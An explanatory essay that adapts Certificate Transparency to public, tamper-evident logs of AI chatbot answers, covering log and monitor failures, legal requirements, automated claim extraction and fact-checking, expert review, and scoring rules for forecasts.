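A log's operator breaks its promise if the log accepts a certificate but doesn't include it in time. In March 2025 three of DigiCert's logs missed the deadline by several days. *DigiCert working to address log issues* (Blevins, 2025) gives the company's explanation that the databases were too small for the number of certificates arriving, and that automatic alerts went off for days without anyone fixing the cause. DigiCert blamed "alert fatigue", gaps in training and unclear responsibility. Google had warned the company on 17 March, but the staff who looked into it the next day saw no major problem.

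All three logs had to close. One had failed at 880 million entries, about the number of answers ChatGPT gives in eight and a half hours. *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome* (Ibarra Lopez, 2025) reports that a fourth log, which DigiCert had warned might also fail, had "unrecoverable errors" and that Chrome retired it in July.

Newer logs avoid the problem by adding each certificate to the tree before returning the signed promise. Aas considers the slight delay worthwhile. An AI log could issue its receipts the same way. It would also need a backup. When a certificate log fails, the web can use the others, but an AI provider whose only log failed would have to stop answering or answer without receipts.

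### Unreliable monitors

Few website owners read the logs themselves. Li, Lin and colleagues estimated in *The Invisible Side of Certificate Transparency* (2021) that an owner would have had to process at least 28 GB of new records a day in 2018. Most therefore depend on a *monitor*, a party that checks a log's entries for problems. Li and colleagues asked five monitoring services for the certificates of 6,000 websites, and none returned a complete list for every site.

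Sun, Lin and colleagues tested six services daily for 52 days in early 2020 (*Certificate Transparency Revisited*, 2024). Each service left between 8.4% and 65.7% of 964,050 certificates out of at least one day's results in which they should have appeared. These figures make some services look worse than they were. The best one, crt.sh, was only slow and eventually returned every certificate. Most of Facebook's misses came from a fault in how it split long lists into pages. Sun and colleagues reported the faults to the services, so today's results may be better.

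Some faults would have helped an attacker. One service was case-sensitive, so a false certificate for "WwW.fAceBOoK.cOm" would not have appeared in a search for "www.facebook.com", although browsers treat the two names as the same.

Sun and colleagues propose independent "watchers" that send the same search to several monitors and compare the results. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) considers a website owner whose hired monitor did not report a false certificate. If monitors had to sign receipts for what they had processed, the owner could prove that the monitor was at fault.

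Both ideas would carry over to AI logs, but the search would be much harder. A monitor can match a website's name letter by letter, whereas an AI system might claim that a company is bankrupt by writing that it "has gone under" or "can't pay its creditors". Software that looks for such rewordings will miss some and raise false alarms.

### Who would notice a false claim?

A website owner who keeps track of the certificates they ordered can immediately recognise a false one. Similarly, people and businesses can recognise some false claims about themselves. If a chatbot says that a particular restaurant failed its last hygiene inspection, the restaurant knows whether this is true and has good reason to object if it isn't. A log could offer alerts to people and businesses named in its entries, but only if the text is readable. In a hash-and-sample log, the restaurant would see the claim only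 if that entry was randomly selected.

Most false claims have no such owner. If a chatbot gives the wrong maximum dose of a painkiller, any pharmacist could spot the error but would have no reason to look for it. The patient who received the answer has the strongest interest in catching the error but may be the least able to recognize it.

Someone therefore has to pay to have the log read. At the one cent per claim assumed earlier, a charity or newspaper could afford automated checks of a random sample every day. A provider could also offer rewards for confirmed errors, as software companies do for security flaws. Rewards would attract experts, but the experts would search where errors are easiest to find, so their results wouldn't show how often the chatbot is wrong.

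A false claim also matters less than a false certificate. One false certificate for google.com endangered hundreds of thousands of people, and the authority's signature proved who had issued it. Every chatbot makes mistakes, so one wrong answer is weak evidence against its provider, and people may disagree about whether it was wrong. A log of claims is therefore more useful for measuring error rates than for identifying providers at fault, except where a single answer did serious harm.

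### Who could refuse unlogged answers?

Browsers could enforce logging because they stand between the website and its visitor and can check every certificate automatically. A chatbot's provider usually also makes the app that displays the answers, so no independent software can reject an answer without a receipt.

**App stores** come closest in reach. Apple and Google could refuse to list a chatbot that doesn't issue receipts. But they review apps, not individual answers, and people can use chatbots on the web instead. Google would also be setting rules for its own chatbot's competitors. Removing a popular assistant would anger its users, a problem browsers face less because a website whose certificate authority loses their trust can buy a certificate from another. App stores could probably enforce a rule that everyone already accepted, but they are unlikely to introduce one.

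**Large customers** can copy the browsers' method most closely. A bank or hospital that connects a model to its own software could program that software to discard any answer without a valid receipt. It could also require receipts in its contract and switch to another provider if the first refused. This would work well for the customer's own traffic but would not help the public, and many customers would be content with a private log. Governments are the most promising buyers because they can ask for public benefits as well as private ones. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend using public procurement to spread independent safety audits, especially in health and defence.

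**Insurers** could charge less to providers with good logs, or refuse to cover those without them, but they would first need evidence that logging reduces losses. A public log might increase insurance claims in the short run by giving injured users better evidence to sue with, so insurers would probably prefer a confidential one. The largest AI companies may also be able to cover their own losses. Insurance therefore gives providers little reason to publish a log, at least until courts start to treat a missing record as a sign of negligence.

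Only **regulators** could require logs from every provider in a market, including those that serve the public directly. But laws are slow to pass and apply only within their jurisdiction, and the missing results in the clinical trials register show that a legal duty doesn't ensure compliance. By contrast, a browser's refusal takes effect immediately, without an inspector or a court case.

The most likely way to make logging mandatory is for governments to require it first in what they buy and later by law. Chrome first required logging for one premium type of certificate, then for a company that had broken the rules, and only later for everyone. A government could similarly begin with the assistants it buys for its own staff, extend the rule to medical chatbots, and require full logging from any provider it catches misreporting accuracy.

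### What the law requires now

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring such a log. It requires automatic logging, but only for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 places the same duty on organisations that use the systems. Article 21 lets the authorities demand a provider's logs if they give reasons.

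The 2026 amendments postponed the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

None of these articles requires anyone to publish the logs, make them tamper-evident or check whether the system's statements were true. The logs must help to identify risks and monitor how the system works, but they need not contain the full text of its answers. A general chatbot doesn't count as high-risk just because people ask it about medicine or money. The six-month minimum would also be too short for many predictions. A provider could delete a forecast about next year's election before anyone could score it.

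The best-known US state laws on advanced AI don't require public logs of outputs either. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents to the state, and New York's RAISE Act has similar rules. Both laws address catastrophic risks, not everyday accuracy. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 US Senate bill, would require developers to submit advanced systems for government testing. This would give officials information about the systems but wouldn't create a public record of their answers.

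### Open to authorities or open to everyone

Brundage and colleagues make a strong case for confidential access. They argue that many details relevant to safety are legitimately secret and take expertise to interpret, so independent auditors should examine them in private and publish their conclusions. Their proposal concerns AI companies' safety and security, but the argument is at least as strong for chatbot logs. These contain private conversations, while certificates mainly reveal the names of websites. An inspector could read complete medical conversations that no provider should ever publish, and would not have to wait for a random draw.

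The case for public access rests on Symantec, where outsiders found the improper certificates even though the company and its partners had auditors. An authority may also lack staff or hesitate to embarrass a large employer. Brundage and colleagues recognise that auditors may go easy on the companies that pay them, so they call for auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. These rules would help, but they wouldn't uncover problems that no auditor thinks to look for.

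A provider can serve both groups with one hash-and-sample log by giving authorities access to the unpublished text under confidentiality rules. An inspector who asks for every answer about a recalled drug could hash each text and compare it with the public log, which would reveal any answer the provider had corrected after logging it. If the provider had labelled its entries by topic, the inspector could also count the entries under that topic and ask for any that were missing.

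## Extracting claims and judging whether they were true

An inspector with a full set of answers, or a reader with a random sample, still has to find out which were right. Most answers make several claims, so judging each answer as a whole could miss a false claim among true ones.

### One answer, step by step

Suppose the daily draw selects this answer, which a chatbot gave on 10 March:

> The central bank last cut rates in September, by a quarter of a point. That was a wise move. The governor opposed it. There is a 70% chance of another cut by 30 June.

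A checker, which may be a person or a program, could handle it like this:

1. It splits the answer into single statements. The first sentence makes two claims, one about the date of the last cut and one about its size.
2. It discards "That was a wise move", which is an opinion, and sets the 70% forecast aside until 30 June.
3. It restores missing context. "The governor opposed it" becomes "The [central bank's] governor opposed [the September rate cut]", with brackets around the added words.
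4. It looks for evidence. The bank's announcement confirms the date and size of the cut, but the minutes show that the governor voted for it.
5. It gives each claim a verdict and cites the evidence. Two claims are supported and the third is contradicted.
6. The provider appeals, citing an August interview in which the governor argued against a cut. A second reviewer changes the verdict to "conflicting evidence".
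7. The log adds the new verdict and the reasons for it as a separate entry. The first verdict stays in the log.

Leaving too much context out of an extracted claim can change the verdict. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of John Smith, who supports government regulations in a podcast about electric vehicles. A checker that shortens this to "John Smith supports government regulations" might find that he opposes regulating healthcare and mark a true statement as false.

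A checker can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a sentence that calls Stephen Miller the architect of President Trump's immigration policies. If the checker shortens it to "Miller has been described as an architect", it might find a John Miller who designs buildings and mark the claim as true.

### From FActScore to Claimify

Researchers have automated most of these steps. FActScore (2023) split AI-written biographies into short facts and counted how many were supported by Wikipedia. SAFE (2024) rewrote each fact so that it made sense on its own, then ran up to five Google searches on it.

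*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) compared FActScore, SAFE and its own method, BAFE, with the majority verdict of three people on 786 facts from biographies. FActScore agreed with the majority only 70.0% of the time, mainly because it had too little information to draw on. SAFE agreed 84.5% of the time and BAFE 89.3%.

Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) report in *VeriFastScore* that checking an answer's claims one by one can take more than 100 seconds. They trained a small model to extract and check all the claims at once.

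Metropolitansky and Larson's method, Claimify, extracts claims but does not judge whether they are true. A language model first removes anything that nobody could verify. It then looks for ambiguity, as in "They will update the policy next year", where "they", "the policy" and "next year" could each mean several things. If the question and the surrounding text settle the meaning, the model rewrites the sentence. Otherwise it discards the whole sentence, including any clear parts. Finally, it splits the remaining sentences into claims. A log that used Claimify should report how many sentences the model discarded, because a chatbot that wrote unclearly would have fewer of its claims checked.

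Metropolitansky and Larson tested Claimify on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot, after three people had marked which sentences contained factual claims. Claimify matched their labels 91.8% of the time. SAFE matched them only 65.0% of the time because it extracted claims from almost every sentence, including opinions. GPT-4o, which also did the extracting, classified 99.0% of Claimify's claims as following from the original text.

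Missing context was a bigger problem. The researchers checked each claim twice, once as extracted and once with all the context put back. With Google as the search engine, the two verdicts differed for about 11.5% of Claimify's claims and 12–13% of the other methods' claims. Some verdicts may have differed only because the longer wording produced different search results.

People who read the extracted claims may not notice such problems. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers read 410 claims and found only 13 that made no sense without more context. "John Smith supports government regulations" makes sense on its own, so it would have passed this check.

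### What current checkers miss

Newer checkers still accept many claims that they should reject. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *EAVer*, tested several on 6,954 claims that people had labelled. SAFE accepted 65.6% of the unsupported claims. EAVer, which groups related claims and searches only when its confidence is low, accepted 35.9%.

EAVer tends to make mistakes on claims that look partly familiar. Einstein received the 1921 Nobel Prize in 1922, so a search for "Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922" finds pages that mention both years, which a checker can easily misread. On a second test set, EAVer was right about 85.1% of the claims it was most confident about and 80.4% of those it was least confident about, but only 67.3% of those in between. Zheng and colleagues think it does better on the least familiar claims because obscure names and technical terms lead to more precise searches.

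In *ElementCheck*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) try to avoid the errors that come from splitting sentences by checking simple sentences whole and taking apart only complicated ones. Their system searches again for any part it can't settle. They tested it on 5,020 sentences from 380 AI-written answers, using labels based on human verdicts. In a version that treated simple and complicated sentences alike, searching again raised the share of unsupported sentences it caught from 16% to 52%. Doubling the number of results from the first search didn't help.

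The system's results also depended on which model gave the verdicts. With GPT-4o-mini, it passed 87% of supported sentences and caught 56% of unsupported ones. With GPT-5.1, it passed only 67% of supported sentences but caught 80% of unsupported ones. If 90% of a chatbot's sentences were supported, the first version would put the chatbot's accuracy at about 82% and the second at about 62%. If a log switched from the first version to the second mid-year, the chatbot would seem to get much worse. Whoever runs the checks should therefore score some of the same entries with both versions before switching.

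Long research reports are harder to check. On *DeepFact*'s 621 test claims, SAFE was right only 55.9% of the time. SAFE reads the short extracts in search results, and checkers of this kind often mark a claim as unsupported when the search fails. *DeepFact*'s own checker, which looks for details in whole documents, was right 83.4% of the time with GPT-4.1 and 87.2% with GPT-5. The best models available in December 2026 would probably do better.

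Some of a checker's apparent errors are errors in the test. *DeepFact* examined cases where its checker disagreed with an older test set, Factcheck-Bench. Many of these disagreements came from doubtful labels or ambiguous claims, and the checker's estimated accuracy rose from 82.0% to 93.0% after this review.

### Experts as judges

Human experts make many mistakes too. *DeepFact* asked PhD-level specialists to check research reports in their own fields, and hid 143 claims with known answers among the rest. The specialists got 60.8% of these right. Of the 143 claims, 120 contained planted errors, so the specialists must have accepted at least 33 false claims.

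The specialists did much better at judging appeals. In each of three later rounds, an AI system challenged the verdicts it disagreed with and gave its evidence, and the specialists decided whether to change them. By the end, their verdicts were correct on 90.9% of the hidden claims. In the first of these rounds, they corrected a wrong verdict on 22.4% of the hidden claims and changed a correct verdict to a wrong one on 2.8%. The three rounds together took about half as much expert time as the original checking.

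A log could work similarly. An AI checker would give the first verdict, anyone could challenge it with evidence, and a human expert would decide. If there were too many challenges to review them all, the experts could review a random selection. *DeepFact* estimates that reviewing three-quarters of the challenges would have given 89.5% accuracy, almost as much as reviewing every one.

### The EBU and BBC news study

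Experts can also judge whole answers. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study organised by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, with the BBC, covers ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. In June and July 2025, journalists at 22 broadcasters from 18 countries evaluated more than 3,000 answers to questions about the news, in 14 languages. They judged whether each answer was accurate, cited its sources properly, separated opinion from fact and gave enough context.

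The EBU's study of AI assistants' answers about the news found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, and a problem of some kind in 81%. Sourcing was the most common serious problem, affecting 31% of answers, and included crediting a news organisation with false information it hadn't published. beSpacific's *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content*, which reposts the EBU's main findings, adds that 20% of answers had major accuracy problems. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing.

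The share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in a BBC study published in February 2025 to 37% in the comparable part of the new study, according to ASIS, an association for security professionals.

An otherwise accurate answer counted toward the 45% if it had one serious sourcing error, so the figure is not the share of claims that were false. The broadcasters also chose the questions, which may differ from what people usually ask. They had an interest in the outcome too, since the EBU and BBC used the report to call for more control over how AI companies use publishers' work. A log's judges should include people without such an interest.

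The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no repeat seems to have appeared. According to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), the EBU was still citing the October 2025 figures in July 2026. The report also asks AI companies to publish their own results regularly for each language and market, which a log could supply.

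In the closest study from 2026, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues asked six chatbots 2,100 factual questions based on same-day BBC reports. The best chatbots got over 90% right when they could choose from a list of answers, but their accuracy fell 11–13% when they had to answer in their own words. Such questions are easy to mark because the researchers already know the answers, but they don't test whether a chatbot puts the facts in context.

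Checking claims one by one has the same limitation. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, reports that chatbots can get their facts right and still support conspiracy theories through poor context and judgement. Such an answer could pass every check in the step-by-step procedure. Experts should therefore also judge a smaller sample of whole answers, as the broadcasters did.

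### Could the system have known?

Suppose the central bank announces an emergency rate cut at noon, and at 12:01 a chatbot gives September as the date of the last cut. The claim is false, but it would be harsh to blame the chatbot.

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposes a standard that allows for this. AI systems should avoid *negligent falsehoods*, which are statements that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. Judges would first decide whether a statement was likely to be false, using all the evidence available to them, including any that emerged after the statement was made. They would then decide whether an AI system could have recognised this when the statement was made, using information it could easily get. If the system lacked information that its developer should have given it, the developer could still be responsible.

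This standard doesn't depend on what the system believed or whether it meant to deceive anyone, which would be hard to establish. It also doesn't depend on how capable the system was, because otherwise a company could excuse its chatbot's falsehoods by using a weak model.

Evans and colleagues suggest comparing an AI system's statement with what other AI systems would say in the same situation. In their example, a sales chatbot says a hat blocks almost all ultraviolet light, when it blocks only one kind. If nearly every similar system would describe the hat more accurately, or say "I don't know", the claim counts as negligent. This test fails if all sales chatbots have the same incentive to exaggerate.

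Their alternative is to have judges and a set of benchmark AI systems each score the statement's accuracy from 0 to 1. The statement would be negligent if both scores fell below a set threshold. For example, with a threshold of 0.3, if the judges scored a false statement at 0.1 and the benchmark systems scored it at 0.6, it would not be negligent, because AI systems of the day rated it as plausible.

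Some questions, such as how minimum wages affect employment, have no settled answer. Evans and colleagues would allow a chatbot to give its view if it acknowledged the disagreement, but might treat an unqualified assertion as negligent.

A log would make negligence easier to judge, because each entry records the time, the model version and whether the system searched the web. If several providers logged answers to the same fixed questions, judges could also compare an answer with the answers other systems gave that day. But an accuracy score should count every false claim, because a false claim can mislead a user whether or not it was negligent. Negligence matters more to a court or regulator deciding whether to penalise the provider.

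Evans and colleagues also want judges to understand a topic at least as well as the system they are judging. In 2021 they could assume that a group of human experts would do better than AI on almost any question. *DeepFact*'s results suggest that experts now need AI's help to check even reports in their own fields.

### Political capture

People with political interests would be tempted to influence a body that decides which AI statements are true. A government could appoint sympathetic judges who rule embarrassing claims false, and AI companies might then train their systems to avoid those claims. Later judges might follow the rulings as precedent, or rely on AI checkers that the first judges had approved. Evans and colleagues take this danger seriously and mention the "Ministry of Truth" from *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

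Evans and colleagues reply that some rules about AI falsehoods will probably develop anyway, so it is better to design them carefully. They would let AI systems express almost any opinion, even one the judges would probably consider false, if it carried a suitable caveat. Judges would rely on evidence rather than precedent and treat many of their verdicts as provisional. Evans and colleagues also suggest several judging bodies, or a decentralised one modelled on Wikipedia, so that no single group could easily control the outcome. But they acknowledge that having more bodies makes it more likely that someone will capture at least one.

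These measures would make capture harder, but a government determined to control the judges could also change the rules. A public log offers some further protection because outsiders can read the claims as well as the verdicts. If a captured body marked true claims as false, a newspaper or a foreign university could check the same claims and publish its own scores. In a hash-and-sample log, though, outsiders could do this only for the sampled answers.

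### Resolving predictions

The test for the central bank forecast, "The bank announces a lower policy rate on or before 30 June", is ambiguous if the bank has two policy rates and lowers only one. A better test would specify the rate, the time zone for the deadline, the web page used to settle the question, and what happens if that page is unavailable. For figures that officials often revise, such as economic growth, the test should specify whether the first or a later estimate counts.

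AI can now resolve most well-written questions. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write 1,499 questions and resolve them a few months later. Three agents based on Gemini 3 Pro looked up each outcome. On the 131 questions where they disagreed, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 broke the tie.

An expert forecaster then resolved 100 of the questions by hand, which took 13 minutes each on average, and found four errors. Two were wrong answers. In the other two, the agents had answered yes or no to questions they should have voided.

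The expert found three questions in the sample that needed voiding. One was sound when the agents wrote it, but a US government shutdown then stopped collection of the data it relied on, leaving no permitted way to settle it. The other two relied on sources that didn't publish the necessary data. Without the tiebreaker, the Gemini agents would have voided none of the 1,499 questions. They tended to trust what a search engine displayed without checking that it came from a source the question allowed.

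Bosse and colleagues at the forecasting company FutureSearch estimate that about 4% of their questions needed voiding. They put the historical rate at about 8% for Metaculus, a forecasting platform where people write the questions. World Monitor voided 74%.

FutureSearch's system drafted 14,073 questions and kept only about a tenth of them, which probably explains part of its success. A log can't discard nine-tenths of a chatbot's forecasts, so it would probably have to void more than 4% of them.

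The provider shouldn't decide which forecasts to void, because it would be tempted to void its failures. An outside body could instead publish each proposed resolution and allow two weeks for objections. Someone who had no part in the first decision would rule on any dispute and add the reasons to the log. If the wording supported both outcomes equally well, the forecast would be void.

### When the judge is wrong

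Even a good judge can make an accurate system look much worse than it is. Suppose a chatbot is right 95% of the time, and the judge gives the wrong verdict on 5% of true claims and 5% of false ones. For 10,000 claims, the expected results are:

| | Judge says true | Judge says false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim is true | 9,025 | 475 | 9,500 |
| Claim is false | 25 | 475 | 500 |
| Total | 9,050 | 950 | 10,000 |

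The chatbot's measured accuracy is 90.5%, but 475 of its 950 apparent mistakes are true claims that the judge wrongly marked false. As in the search for rare errors, such false alarms are common because most claims are true.

If the judge's error rate *e* is the same for true and false claims, a log can correct for it. The measured accuracy *m* and the true accuracy *a* are related by:

*m* = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

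and therefore:

*a* = (*m* − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*)

In the example, this gives (0.905 − 0.05) / 0.90 = 0.95.

The correction works only if the log's operators know the judge's error rate. If they checked 100 verdicts by hand and found five errors, the judge's true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 9%, which would put the chatbot's accuracy between about 92% and 99%. Having the judge check more of the chatbot's claims wouldn't narrow this range much, but checking 2,000 verdicts by hand would narrow it to about 94–96%. The operators could also hide claims with known answers among the real ones, as *DeepFact* did.

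Appeals correct some of the judge's errors, but they can bias the score upwards because a provider has no reason to appeal when the judge marks a false claim as true. Suppose a chatbot makes 10,000 claims, 9,500 of them true, and the judge accepts 36% of the false ones, about the same share as EAVer did. If the provider successfully appeals every true claim marked false, all 9,500 true claims and 180 false ones will count as correct, and the chatbot will score 96.8% instead of 95%. Outsiders therefore need the right to appeal against favourable verdicts too, and enough readable text to find the wrong ones.

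## Scoring claims and predictions

After judges decide which statements were true, the log's operators need to summarize thousands of verdicts in a few numbers that readers can compare. The choice of score matters most for predictions, because some scores reward exaggeration.

### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

The Brier score is (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the stated probability and *o* is the outcome (1 or 0). Suppose the true chance of a rate cut is 70%. A chatbot that gives 70% has an expected score of 0.21, as in the first example. If it gives 90%, which sounds more decisive, its expected score is 0.7 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.25, no better than if it had given 50%.

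For any true chance *p*, the expected score is:

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)²

The first part depends only on the event, so the chatbot can't change it. The second part penalizes the chatbot for stating any probability other than *p*, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule.

The logarithmic score, −ln(*q*), is also proper. Here *q* is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and lower is again better. A simpler score, the absolute difference between *f* and *o*, is not proper. The table shows the expected scores when the true chance is 70%.

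| Stated probability | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Plain gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 99% | 0.29 | 1.39 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

A chatbot scored on the plain gap between its forecast and the outcome does best on average by claiming to be certain. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, shows that this holds unless the chance is exactly 50%.

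The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most near certainty. If an event doesn't happen, raising the forecast from 99% to 99.99% increases the Brier penalty only from 0.98 to 1.00 but doubles the logarithmic penalty from 4.6 to 9.2. The logarithmic score therefore suits subjects such as drug safety, where a 1 in 100 risk is very different from a 1 in 10,000 risk. But one absurd forecast can outweigh many good ones, and a wrong forecast of 100% makes the average infinite. A log that uses this score needs a published cap, such as treating anything above 99.9% as 99.9%. The Brier score is probably safer for a headline figure.

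Brier scores are hard to read, so Kučinskas and colleagues convert the average into a "Brier Index", (1 − √Brier score) × 100. Perfect forecasts score 100, and always saying 50% scores 50. They originally wrote that the index was also a proper score. A reader pointed out that for a single forecast it reduces to the plain gap between forecast and outcome, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which published the index, acknowledged the error. The institute says its own rankings are unaffected. A log could use the index safely by averaging the Brier scores first and converting only the average. Converting each forecast separately would reward forecasters for overstating their certainty.

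### Calibration and information

Even a well-calibrated forecaster's results vary by chance. If it assigns a 70% probability to each of 100 events, about 61 to 79 of them will usually happen.

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. Suppose 300 of 1,000 events happen. One chatbot gives every event a 30% chance. Another gives 250 events a 90% chance, and 225 of them happen. It gives the other 750 a 10% chance, and 75 of them happen. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second has a lower, and therefore better, Brier score of 0.09, compared with 0.21 for the first.

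The average Brier score combines three quantities:

Brier score = base uncertainty + calibration error − discrimination

Base uncertainty is the score a forecaster would get by giving every event the overall rate as its probability, here 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probability and how often events given that probability happened. Discrimination is the average squared gap between how often those events happened and the overall rate. The second chatbot's discrimination is 0.25 × (0.9 − 0.3)² + 0.75 × (0.1 − 0.3)² = 0.12 and its calibration error is 0, so its score is 0.21 + 0 − 0.12 = 0.09.

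If the second chatbot had said 99% and 1% instead of 90% and 10%, its Brier score would have risen only from 0.09 to 0.098. But its most confident forecasts would have been wrong ten times as often as those probabilities implied. The operators should therefore publish a calibration table as well as the average score.

Poor calibration is often easy to fix. A standard method, Platt scaling, fits a curve to past results and uses it to adjust a system's stated probabilities. Metaculus, the forecasting platform, found that this improved AI systems' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. A provider could fit the curve to results in its own log, as long as it corrected each forecast before logging it and showed users the corrected number. Corrections made afterwards can mislead. Metaculus describes a paper in which a language model's corrected forecasts scored 0.0934, beating a human crowd's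 0.0952. The model scored 0.0999 before correction, and nobody had applied the same correction to the crowd's forecasts.

Good calibration overall can also hide poor calibration on particular subjects. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some important areas. AI progress may be one such area. According to Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), top human and AI forecasters in summer 2026 gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of a set of famous mathematics questions, by the end of the year. AI then solved one. A single miss proves little, since one in 20 events given a 5% chance should happen, but Alexander says forecasters have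 underestimated AI progress every year.

### Claims without a probability

Most of a chatbot's claims come without a probability. The simplest way to score them is to count the errors, which treats every claim as a 100% forecast. A correct claim gets a Brier score of 0 and a wrong one gets 1, so the average is the error rate. This is reasonable for claims stated without hedging, but it treats "The bank probably cut rates in September" as if the chatbot had been certain.

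The operators could instead group claims by wording. Suppose 98% of a chatbot's unqualified claims are true, as are 80% of those with "probably" and 55% of those with "may". Readers would then know what each word means when this chatbot uses it, without anyone having to decide what it should mean.

To include claims hedged with words like "probably" in a Brier score, the operators would have to assign each word a probability. If 80% of the "probably" claims are true, reading the word as 80% gives them an average score of 0.16, while reading it as 60% gives a worse 0.20. The operators should publish these probabilities before scoring starts so that they can't choose the ones that give the chatbot a better score.

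Alternatively, the provider's software could ask the model for the probability that each claim is true and log its reply before anyone checks the claim, which would allow a proper score. But the user would not have seen that probability, so the score would measure how well the model can judge its own claims, not how well it informed the user.

An error rate also doesn't reflect how often a chatbot declines to answer. One remedy is to give one point for a correct claim, none for "I don't know", and minus nine for a wrong claim. A claim with probability *p* of being true then has an expected score of *p* − 9(1 − *p*), which is above zero only if *p* is above 90%. Operators might set a larger penalty for a medical log than for a log of film trivia. With any penalty, they should also report the share of questions the chatbot declined.

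### Why raw averages mislead

Suppose a system predicts only events that have a 95% chance of happening, and assigns each one a probability of 95%. Its expected Brier score is 0.95 × 0.05² + 0.05 × 0.95² = 0.0475, which it can achieve without special skill.

Highly skilled forecasters do worse than that on harder questions. The company Good Judgment sells forecasts by *superforecasters*, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. Its *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports that their forecasts from the day before the election scored 0.086 on 16 US Senate races.

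The fairest comparison uses the same questions on the same day. Polymarket is a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a probability. On the same 16 races, its prices scored 0.101. But with so few questions, one race could move either score by more than the gap between them. The Alaska race was still undecided when Good Judgment published these figures, which assumed that one candidate would win. If the other won, the scores would be 0.108 and 0.130.

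Users ask different chatbots different questions, so a log often can't be used to compare systems this way. Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* explains how its benchmark, ForecastBench, adjusts for difficulty instead. If a question has a market price, its difficulty is the market's Brier score, which is subtracted from the chatbot's. Suppose the market gives a rate cut an 80% chance, a chatbot says 70%, and the central bank cuts rates. The market scores 0.04 and the chatbot 0.09, so the chatbot's adjusted score is +0.05, slightly worse than the market. If the bank holds rates, the market scores 0.64 and the chatbot 0.49, so the adjusted score is −0.15, better than the market.

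For questions without a market price, ForecastBench estimates the difficulty of each question and the skill of each forecaster together. For example, chatbot A scores 0.04 on question 1 and 0.30 on question 2, while chatbot B scores 0.25 on question 2 and 0.36 on question 3, where lower scores are better. A has the better average, 0.17 against 0.305, but B did better by 0.05 on question 2, the only one they both answered. The estimate is therefore that B is better by 0.05 and that question 1 was easy. Real data includes thousands of overlapping answers, which make the estimates much more reliable.

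Readers of a log can also compare a system with a simple rule, called a *baseline*. The skill score is 1 − (system's Brier score ÷ baseline's Brier score). The system that always says 95% has a skill score of zero against the rule "say 95%". Suppose a central bank cut rates in 30% of past quarters and does the same during the scoring period. Always saying 30% would earn a Brier score of 0.21, so a chatbot that scored 0.18 would have a skill score of 14%. A weak baseline makes a system look better, so the provider should name the baseline in its scoring plan before the period starts.

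### ForecastBench

Each round of ForecastBench has 500 questions of two types. Software generates the *dataset questions* from regularly updated data such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The *market questions* come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, and entrants see the market's price from ten days before their forecasts are due.

Market questions are meant to test judgement about unusual events, but the question types overlap. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that "Will July 2026 be the warmest July on record?" was a market question, although climate records can answer it.

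A new entry waits 50 days before it appears on the main leaderboard, so that enough questions can resolve. A preliminary leaderboard shows results after about ten days, using only dataset questions. The Institute considers these early results robust, but they can change. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard in March 2026, and only one was still above them in April.

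Some predictions take years to resolve. In a conference presentation, ForecastBench (2025) describes a stopgap for market questions, which is to score forecasts against the crowd's current forecast, then against the outcome once it is known. A log could do the same for long-range predictions, but it should label the interim scores as provisional, because a forecaster who rightly disagrees with the crowd can score poorly until the outcome is known.

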